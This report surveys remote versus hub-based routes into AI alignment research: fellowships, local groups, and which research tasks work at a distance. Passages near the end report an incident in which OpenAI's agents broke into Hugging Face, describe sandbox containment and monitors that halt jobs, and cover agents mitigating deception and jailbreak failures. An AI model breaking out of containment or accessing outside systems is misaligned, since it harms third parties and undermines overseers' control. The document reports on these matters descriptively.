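Longer remote projects take a few months of evenings and weekends. AI Safety Camp puts people into online teams that meet every week. According to Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*, the 2026 camp ran from January to April with 27 projects, and participants worked 10 hours a week. The 2024 camp had 159 participants and only two staff, its organisers reported in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. The camp doesn't seem to publish an acceptance rate.

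The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, also remotely. In spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 three-month projects, about 50% more than in the previous round, and most required 5 to 20 hours a week. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, people who applied for one or two projects in autumn 2025 had a 13% chance of being accepted to at least one, compared with 20% for three to five projects and 33% for six to ten. Individual projects had between 5 and 249 applicants.

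Researchers usually move from online communities to a physical hub through MATS. Its winter 2027 fellowship lasts 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, and MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month and covers their housing, meals and travel. It allows remote participation only for exceptional candidates, case by case. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 of them (5.7%) received offers. Among those who received offers, 107 had applied for the empirical track and 36 for the theory track (applicants could choose several). MATS says about three-quarters of fellows stay on for an extension of up to a year.

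*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) shows how these steps fit together for one applicant, who spent about 61 hours applying to seven programmes. SPAR at first rejected yeedrag from every project by mistake, and two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag got in touch to ask what had happened. After the remote project with SPAR, yeedrag had three applications rejected or unanswered, and received two offers and a place on Astra, an in-person fellowship in Berkeley. All five in-person programmes paid their fellows, while the two online ones did not.

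Programs at physical hubs sometimes use remote work to select participants. In the winter of 2023–24, people hoping to work with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, spent a month on a remote curriculum that ended in a research sprint. MATS used the results to help decide who would go to Berkeley.

### How strangers judge one another

A mentor in Berkeley can't have met most of her applicants, but she can read their posts, run their code and see how they responded to criticism. MATS tells applicants that publications, blog posts and open-source projects can all show their ability. It also recommends joining SPAR first.

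Software developers treat public work the same way. In *Career Concerns As Public Good*, Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024) followed about 22,900 GitHub developers who moved to a new place between 2015 and 2021. About a third changed jobs at the same time. Because moving could itself affect how much someone codes, they compared those who changed jobs with developers who moved for other reasons. They used difference-in-differences, the method Fackler and colleagues applied to the lockdowns.

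Before the move, the job changers' open-source activity was about 12% higher than the comparison predicted. Some of them were contributing for the first time. The extra work was mainly in web development, data engineering and the best-paid programming languages, and went to projects that made the developer more visible. Other users bookmarked and copied these projects less often, which suggests the projects were less useful to the community.

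Alignment researchers may face the same temptation. A newcomer who wants a fellowship has a reason to post a striking new idea instead of checking someone else's result, even if the check would be more useful to the field. Programmes can counter this incentive. SPAR, for example, recommends replicating published papers as a first project.

The increase was larger among developers who moved to another country, perhaps because employers there had fewer other ways to judge them. It disappeared among those who joined the biggest technology companies. The study doesn't show whether the extra code got developers hired. On that question, Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck cite a 2013 survey in which recruiters considered GitHub activity a stronger sign of technical ability than a CV. They also cite research on an online job marketplace, where detailed public records of past work improved people's later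 chances, especially those of inexperienced workers.

Public work seems to matter for alignment fellowships too. MATS (2026) analysed applications from five cohorts and found that an applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in, but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards. However, everything in the applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in later ratings, depending on the cohort, although the summary of the analysis says "at most ~25%".

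Knowing someone in the field still helps. In summer 2026, mentors shortlisted 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the others, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Applicants with such a referee may also have been better prepared. But 140 of the 189 shortlisted applicants (74%) had no such referee, so people without one still had a chance.

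MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports on a question that asked applicants to rank several risks from AI. MATS scored how closely each answer matched a reference ranking, and mentors shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the highest-scoring fifth and 3.8% of those in the lowest. Someone who has spent a year reading LessWrong probably has an advantage because they know roughly what order the field would choose. Applicants may therefore score well by agreeing with the field as well as by understanding it.

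### What the alumni figures show

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) answered. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The share among all alumni would be about 36% if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, and about 90% if all of them were.

The true figure was probably near the top of that range. MATS has since reported that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. This doesn't measure how many would have done so without MATS, since people who win a place on a competitive fellowship tend to have other options. MATS's job advert *Impact Analyst* (2026) describes the organisation's understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be".

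In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentors, and 63% had met a research collaborator. One wrote that working as an independent researcher was "incredibly grueling and lonesome". A remote programme can provide a mentor for an hour a week, but it can't as easily put researchers in a building with many others working on similar problems.

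The most common kind of publication by these alumni was a LessWrong post, so readers at home could also learn from research that people had done together in Berkeley.

Nobody seems to have published figures on where MATS alumni live. The employers that MATS names include Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and METR, which are based in the Bay Area, and Google DeepMind, UK AISI and Apollo Research, which are based in London. This suggests many alumni stay in one of the two hubs. But MATS picked well-known employers for its list, and some of them have staff elsewhere.

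AI Safety Camp provides better evidence about what an online programme can do on its own. Holton and Yagudin evaluated it for the consultancy Arb Research in January 2024, at the camp's request. Two of Arb's directors had attended the camp. The survey received answers from only 24 people, about a tenth of all participants, and four of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research.

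To get around the low response, Holton and Yagudin also traced the careers of 101 people who had attended three fully online camps. Twenty-one of them published on AI for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp project. Excluding people who already had relevant research experience left eight who might plausibly have changed careers because of the camp. Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000–30,000 each. That estimate depends on guessing what people would have done without the camp, and nearly everyone who applied was already interested in the subject.

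Of the four people they chose as examples, one was at Redwood Research in Berkeley and another at Apollo Research in London, but the third was doing a doctorate in Bristol and the fourth worked for EleutherAI. AI Safety Camp lists a job at OpenAI among its alumni's positions but says it considers working there net negative.

The claims for online courses are harder to believe. BlueDot Impact says 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, which would be 2,500 people if it applied to all of its 10,000 alumni. But in an October 2026 interview on BlueDot Impact's blog, Dewi Erwan, who helped build the organisation, estimated that only two or three thousand people in the world work full-time on making AI go well. BlueDot says on its course page that hundreds of its alumni do. The 25% must therefore include many other kinds of job or leave out many people who took a course.

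### What Melbourne lost

Local groups can lose their leading members when people move to a hub. In the 2010s, Melbourne had one of the strongest local groups in the rationality community, a network around the LessWrong forum whose members try to reason better and often worry about AI. The Melbourne group had set up charities, start-ups and shared houses before many of its leading members moved to the Bay Area. This account comes from *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*, a post by an organiser in Vancouver who heard it from people who had left.

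The people who moved thought they could do more overseas to prevent a catastrophe, and they may well have been right. Helen Toner, a Melbourne graduate, later sat on OpenAI's board, which would have been much harder from Australia. But Toner told the organiser that she was uneasy about a whole generation leaving at once. Melbourne had been producing capable people for years, and their departure might have stopped it from producing more.

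Both readings can be true, because one is about what the movers achieved and the other is about what happened to the place they left. Choosing between them would require knowing what the movers would have done in Melbourne and how many people the group would have trained. The organiser thought the Melbourne group was doing well again, partly because the local effective altruism group had grown, but called this a lucky exception.

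Groups in other cities also lost members. Seattle's group lost at least six in less than two years, and its reading group stopped meeting regularly for over a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger from the New York group, wrote that most of its leading members had ended up in Berkeley and that the group had collapsed and stayed that way for years. These were mainly social and volunteer groups, so we can't tell from their decline how much alignment research was lost.

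US residence rules kept most of the Vancouver group's members in Canada, but the group still declined. People who had visited Berkeley for workshops came home convinced that nothing like it was possible in Vancouver, and many lost interest. The group recovered after its members stopped idealising Berkeley and concentrated on their own community. A hub can evidently weaken a local group without drawing its members away. However, one commenter blamed the workshops, saying that people who lived in Berkeley felt the same slump after attending them.

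The organiser also argued that Berkeley was harming itself by taking people faster than local groups could replace them. Suppose a group has ten experienced members and trains two more each year. If four people move to the hub every year, the group will have sent 20 people after five years, but nobody will be left. If two move every year, sending 20 people takes ten years, but the group stays the same size and can keep sending more.

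The better rate depends partly on how soon the most important decisions about AI will be made. Someone who expects them within five years might reasonably want 20 people in Berkeley now, while someone who expects them in 20 years should want the Melbourne group to survive.

### Is the online community a complement to the hub?

Online communities seem to complement physical hubs, since some people move from forums to fellowships. The communities find people whom researchers at the hub would never have met, teach them the basics and give them something to show a mentor. In turn, researchers at the hub write work that people at home can read, and the hub is a place those people can aim to join.

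If online communities were substitutes for physical hubs, we would expect most people who finished a remote project to go on to another remote project or a remote job. As SPAR and similar programmes grew, fewer people would apply for in-person fellowships, and employers would stop paying for offices in expensive cities. Experienced researchers would start to leave the hubs, since they could do the same work with the same colleagues from somewhere cheaper.

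Online and in-person programmes have so far grown together. MATS began running three fellowships a year in 2026, when SPAR held its largest round. BlueDot advertises MATS and Astra as possible next steps after its course, and EleutherAI's volunteers left a Discord server for jobs at companies with offices. But growing together is weak evidence that the two kinds of programme support each other, because public interest in AI safety was rising and would have helped both even if they competed for the same people.

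The available figures also undercount people who use online communities instead of physical hubs. Programmes count the alumni who get jobs at well-known organisations. A programmer in Warsaw who reads the forums and fixes bugs in an interpretability tool, but never applies for anything, won't appear in any of these surveys.

If in-person fellowships offer thousands of dollars a month and remote ones offer nothing, people may also move for the money rather than to be around other researchers. OpenAI's fellowship, which let people work remotely or in Berkeley, would allow a fairer comparison if OpenAI published how many fellows chose each option and how well they did.

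MATS could run a better test with data it may already have. For summer 2026, mentors shortlisted 189 applicants, and 126 received offers while 63 went on a waiting list. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff were probably very similar, especially since applications predict performance so poorly. MATS could estimate how much the fellowship added by comparing the fellows' research three years later with that of applicants who stayed on the waiting list. The comparison couldn't separate the effect of being in Berkeley from the effects of the mentor, the money and having MATS on a CV.

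Online communities have already largely replaced physical hubs for the early steps of becoming a researcher. A newcomer can learn the basics, find a mentor and finish a first project without leaving home. But this probably increases the number of people who want to move to a hub later, because more of them get far enough to have a reason. An online community can therefore substitute for a hub when someone is starting out, while complementing hubs in the field as a whole.

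### People who stay away

Some researchers, such as Vanessa Kosoy and Steven Byrnes, do well without moving to a hub. MATS will consider remote applicants for its impact analyst job, though the other locations it lists are Berkeley and London. A few people want to leave the hub. One member of the Berkeley rationality community, quoted in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*, felt a need to leave "whether or not there's a community somewhere else".

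Some researchers would like to go to a hub but can't. MATS accepts people of all nationalities, and about half of its fellows are international, but that share doesn't include people who were refused a visa or who didn't apply because they expected a refusal. The fellowship covers housing only while it lasts. To stay afterwards, a fellow from abroad usually needs an employer that will sponsor a visa and a salary that will cover rent in San Francisco or London.

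Family and work keep many people at home too. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week, part-time programme for people who can't pause their careers or leave their families for months. Even remote programmes can be hard to join, because most are unpaid. A student with rich parents can find ten hours a week more easily than a nurse who works nights. AI Safety Camp has asked donors to fund stipends for its participants, but it proposed only $1,000 for each team member and $1,500 for each project leader.

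Organisers can also bring people together for a few days near where they already live. When Apart held a worldwide hackathon for the Global South, a local group rented a house in Bogotá for the weekend, and participants from other cities slept there. AI Safety Colombia's *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* puts the total cost at about $3,430, or $104 per attendee. The teams finished about 11 reports, and about four were recognised in the worldwide event. The organiser believed Bogotá was the only site with expert mentors present all weekend, which may have helped. The cost was low partly because Apart provided the prizes, judges and online platform.

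## Which alignment tasks have been done at a distance

How much a researcher loses by staying at home depends on what she works on. Some alignment work needs only a laptop and a public model. Other work needs hundreds of chips, regular advice from someone experienced, or access to a model that a company hasn't released.

### Looking inside open-weight models

Researchers can study training dynamics, meaning how a model changes as it learns, using the saved checkpoints of EleutherAI's Pythia models. EleutherAI also published the order of the models' training data. A student in Nairobi can compare a small Pythia model before and after it learned to do something, look up the text it was trained on in between, and test her explanation of the change without asking anyone's permission.

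Researchers have also added to Pythia from a distance. EleutherAI had trained each model size from only one random starting point, so a surprising result could have been due to chance. In 2025 a group that included researchers in Amsterdam, Cambridge and Copenhagen released the PolyPythias. They had trained five of the smaller sizes nine more times each, and published thousands of checkpoints from the 45 new runs.

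Distance is a small obstacle in this kind of work. Pythia's size and age are a bigger one. Its largest model has only 12 billion parameters and is more than three years old, so findings from it may not hold for the models people now worry about. Many newer open-weight models are much stronger, but their developers rarely publish training data or checkpoints. Marin publishes both, which may help with this problem.

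### Deep Ignorance

An open-weight model is hard to make safe because anyone who downloads it can retrain it. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, and a user can undo them with no more than several hundred steps of further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested leaving dangerous biology out of the training data, so that the model would have no such knowledge for retraining to recover.

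They began with a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model had drawn from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. The strictest filter removed the rest. A milder version sent some of them to a small classifier, a program trained on expert-labelled examples, to identify harmless ones to keep, such as an ordinary biology lesson. The whole pipeline used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

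The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using the same design as a Pythia model. By the six-operations rule, each took about 23 billion trillion operations, roughly half as many as GPT-NeoX-20B.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed biology when they weren't given a list of choices, and their general knowledge didn't measurably suffer. The team attacked the models by retraining them on 305 million tokens of biology text, which took about 17 hours on two chips, but they still resisted after 10,000 steps. Circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that scrambles a finished model's handling of dangerous topics, quickly stopped working after harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the removed knowledge.

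The protection has limits. Every model failed when the attackers both retrained it and put the relevant passage in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues admit that someone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run more than 10,000. They think good data would be harder to get, since the harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge they used cost its makers more than $200,000. Their models were also weaker than others of the same size.

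The ten authors came from EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI led the filtering and training, and Stephen Casper of UK AISI led the attacks and the tests of rival safeguards. This division suits people in different places because a trained model is a file that people can attack without having been present for its training. One person coordinated logistics between EleutherAI and UK AISI. CoreWeave donated the chips used to develop the filters, and the attacks ran on a British public computing cluster.

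The study is good evidence that a small team spread across organisations can do expensive safety experiments, though we don't know how often its members met. It is much weaker evidence about volunteers, since employers or funders paid the people who did most of the work.

### Benchmarks with many contributors

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The work of writing one is easy to divide, and some benchmark papers have very long author lists. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal, Akinwande et al., 2024) has 96 authors. The list doesn't show how much each person did, and the open-source and Polymath records suggest that a small group probably did most of the work.

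Outsiders can also find faults in benchmarks. The biology test in *Deep Ignorance* was a public set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing. O'Brien could fix this because the questions were public. He dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

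EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh also founded the EvalEval Coalition, a worldwide group that is trying to agree on common ways to report results. A distributed network suits this work because a standard has little value if only one office uses it.

Expert time is the main constraint on writing test questions. A volunteer can write a question about flattery in an evening, but a good question about virology has to be written by a virologist and checked by somebody. Public questions can also end up in a model's training data, and publishing questions that test dangerous skills may itself be harmful.

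### Mathematical theory and Timaeus

Mathematical theory needs very little equipment, and infra-Bayesianism developed largely in forum posts. Timaeus, a non-profit built around such work, started in 2023 with people in Australia and Europe. It applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to neural networks.

The learning coefficient, one of the theory's central quantities, measures how quickly the set of good parameter values shrinks as the permitted error gets smaller. For example, two models might each have a single parameter w, with an error of w² in the first and w⁴ in the second. If the error may be at most 0.0001, w can be up to 0.01 away from zero in the first model and up to 0.1 away in the second. Making the limit 10,000 times stricter shrinks the permitted range by a factor of 100 in the first model but only 10 in the second. Their coefficients are 1/2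 and 1/4, because 10,000 to the power 1/2 is 100 and 10,000 to the power 1/4 is 10.

A real network has billions of parameters, so researchers have to estimate the coefficient by sampling. A sudden change in it during training may mean that the network has reorganised how it solves a problem. Researchers anywhere can test this part of the theory on public checkpoints, and that kind of experiment already works well at a distance.

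Nobody seems to have compared Timaeus's output with what the same people would have produced in one building. The Equational Theories Project, which answered its last question in April 2025, shows that a large online group can prove many theorems, but its organisers chose problems that split easily. In alignment theory, the difficulty is more often deciding which definitions are worth having. Few people can judge that, and a proof assistant can't.

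### Unreleased models

Until recently, outside testers mostly reached frontier models through external interfaces, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper summary from September 2026. They could do that from anywhere. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late and cover too little. A model can do harm inside the company developing it before its release, and the danger depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. Apollo's example is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a problem that arose long before there was a finished model to test.

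The same incidents have made companies more careful about outside connections. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company was making the change after a series of these incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company contains models in sandboxes, or closed computing environments, during research. Monitoring software automatically stops a job if it detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research jobs, a halt order must stop the model's output within 35 seconds.

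EleutherAI and bbchallenge worked because many people in different places could access the same files. Each extra connection to an unreleased model, however, is another way it could escape or be stolen, so rules for containing the model tend to exclude remote researchers too. A company could follow these rules and still give approved testers a secure remote connection. But GovAI counts stronger security among the advantages of embedding assessors inside a company, and companies so far seem to share that view.

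In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and promises "a secure, on-site environment". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about what this means:

- Its staff work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, on devices that OpenAI provides.
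- OpenAI approves each of them beforehand and decides on any request for further access.
- They can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read the models' raw reasoning.
- They can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can ask them to remove other non-public information.

Transluce takes no payment, and it can say publicly what OpenAI refused and whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

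The other arrangements are similar. A six-person Apollo team will work within OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Six METR employees received workspace and company equipment at Anthropic in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Being in the building doesn't guarantee full access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad the pilot was happening at all but agreed that it fell short of the promise. Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

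People elsewhere can read the assessors' reports but may not be able to check them. METR was free to state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR, whereas anyone could check bbchallenge's proof.

Distant researchers may still contribute indirectly. Transluce can bring some of its own tools and tests into OpenAI, so a good public test written in Warsaw could be run on an unreleased model, though the test's author might never learn the result.

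### Mentoring and choosing what to work on

Newcomers can get a mentor online through programmes such as SPAR. EleutherAI's online summer programme lasts five weeks, which is long enough to learn how to finish a small project but probably too short to learn which projects are worth starting, a skill researchers often call taste.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured something close to this skill in *TASTE*. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Agreement with members of the other pair was 53% before the discussion and 68% for revised judgments that the researcher felt strongly confident about.

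The partners can't have produced the increase simply by persuading each other, because the comparison was with people outside the conversation. Some of the early disagreements came from a researcher misreading a proposal, which a colleague could easily correct. Restricting the comparison to confident judgments also contributed to the increase, so discussion doesn't explain all of it. Still, part of what people call taste seems to improve when researchers explain their reasons to each other, which they can do on a video call.

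The researchers' agreement doesn't show that they were right, because nobody had carried out the proposals and a field can agree on a mistake. They also worked fast. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, whereas a good supervisor may think about a student's project for weeks.

### What AI agents change

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents could do a whole class of alignment experiments by themselves. The agents tried to reduce ten failures in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards).

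Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitoring program had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it to a forum that the others could read. The arrangement, including the leaderboard, resembles that of bbchallenge.

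The score was the geometric mean of the progress on several benchmarks. If a method closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and made no progress on a third, its ordinary average would be 53%, but its geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore couldn't win by fixing only the easy part of a problem. The evaluators also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general tasks.

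In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents reduced all ten alignment failures, and their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

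The comparison favoured the agents, which tried about 150 methods per failure, while the researchers couldn't test an idea and improve it. The scores were also noisy, so the best of 150 will overstate how good that method is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people then refine them. But giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, so people may have less to add during the search than one would hope.

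For volunteers, the cost of these experiments matters more than who won. Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an earlier experiment that took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Its agents scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means a model did as well as one trained on correct answers. A small online group could raise enough money for an experiment like the first and, with some luck, for one like the second.

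Agents are much worse at judging research. On the 92 pairs of proposals in *TASTE*, the best model chose the experts' favourite 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another researcher. With so few pairs, 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The model chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues suspect that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was given.

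### Do volunteers and agents suit the same tasks?

AI agents and online volunteers largely do best on the same problems, those that split into pieces and where each result is easy to check. Prime gaps and six-state Turing machines suited both. In alignment, the ten failures that the agents reduced are the kind of problem a weekend hackathon might have taken on.

Some alignment tasks are closed to volunteers but open to a company's AI agents, for reasons unrelated to difficulty. An outside programmer can't search an unreleased model's training records for signs of deception, but the company can give its own agents permission to do so. Automation may therefore take over the work that outsiders do best without giving them access to the rest.

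Automated research also creates work for people. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that it could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three such experiments at the non-profit Arcadia Impact, calls for better tools for inspecting what the agents did. Volunteers could do some of this inspection if the code and logs were public. But inspection requires judgment that newcomers lack. They used to develop that judgment partly by doing the easier experiments that agents can now do for $4 an hour.

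| Task | What it needs | Best distributed example | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and training dynamics | Open parameters and checkpoints, modest computing power | PolyPythias, 2025 | Fully documented models are mostly small or old |
| Safeguards for open-weight models | Large computing clusters, people to attack the models | O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 | Paying for or borrowing the computers |
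| Evaluations and benchmarks | Many questions, expert checking | Repair of a public biology test by O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 | Expert time, and questions that models can guess |
| Mathematical theory | Time, and a few readers who can follow it | Timaeus, since 2023 | Knowing whether the theory describes real models |
| Work on unreleased models | A company's permission, secrecy, contact with its staff | No clear example; assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic work on site, 2026 | Security rules and redactions |
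| Mentoring and choosing directions | Regular feedback from experienced people | EleutherAI's summer programme, 2025 | Judgment is slow to teach and hard to measure |
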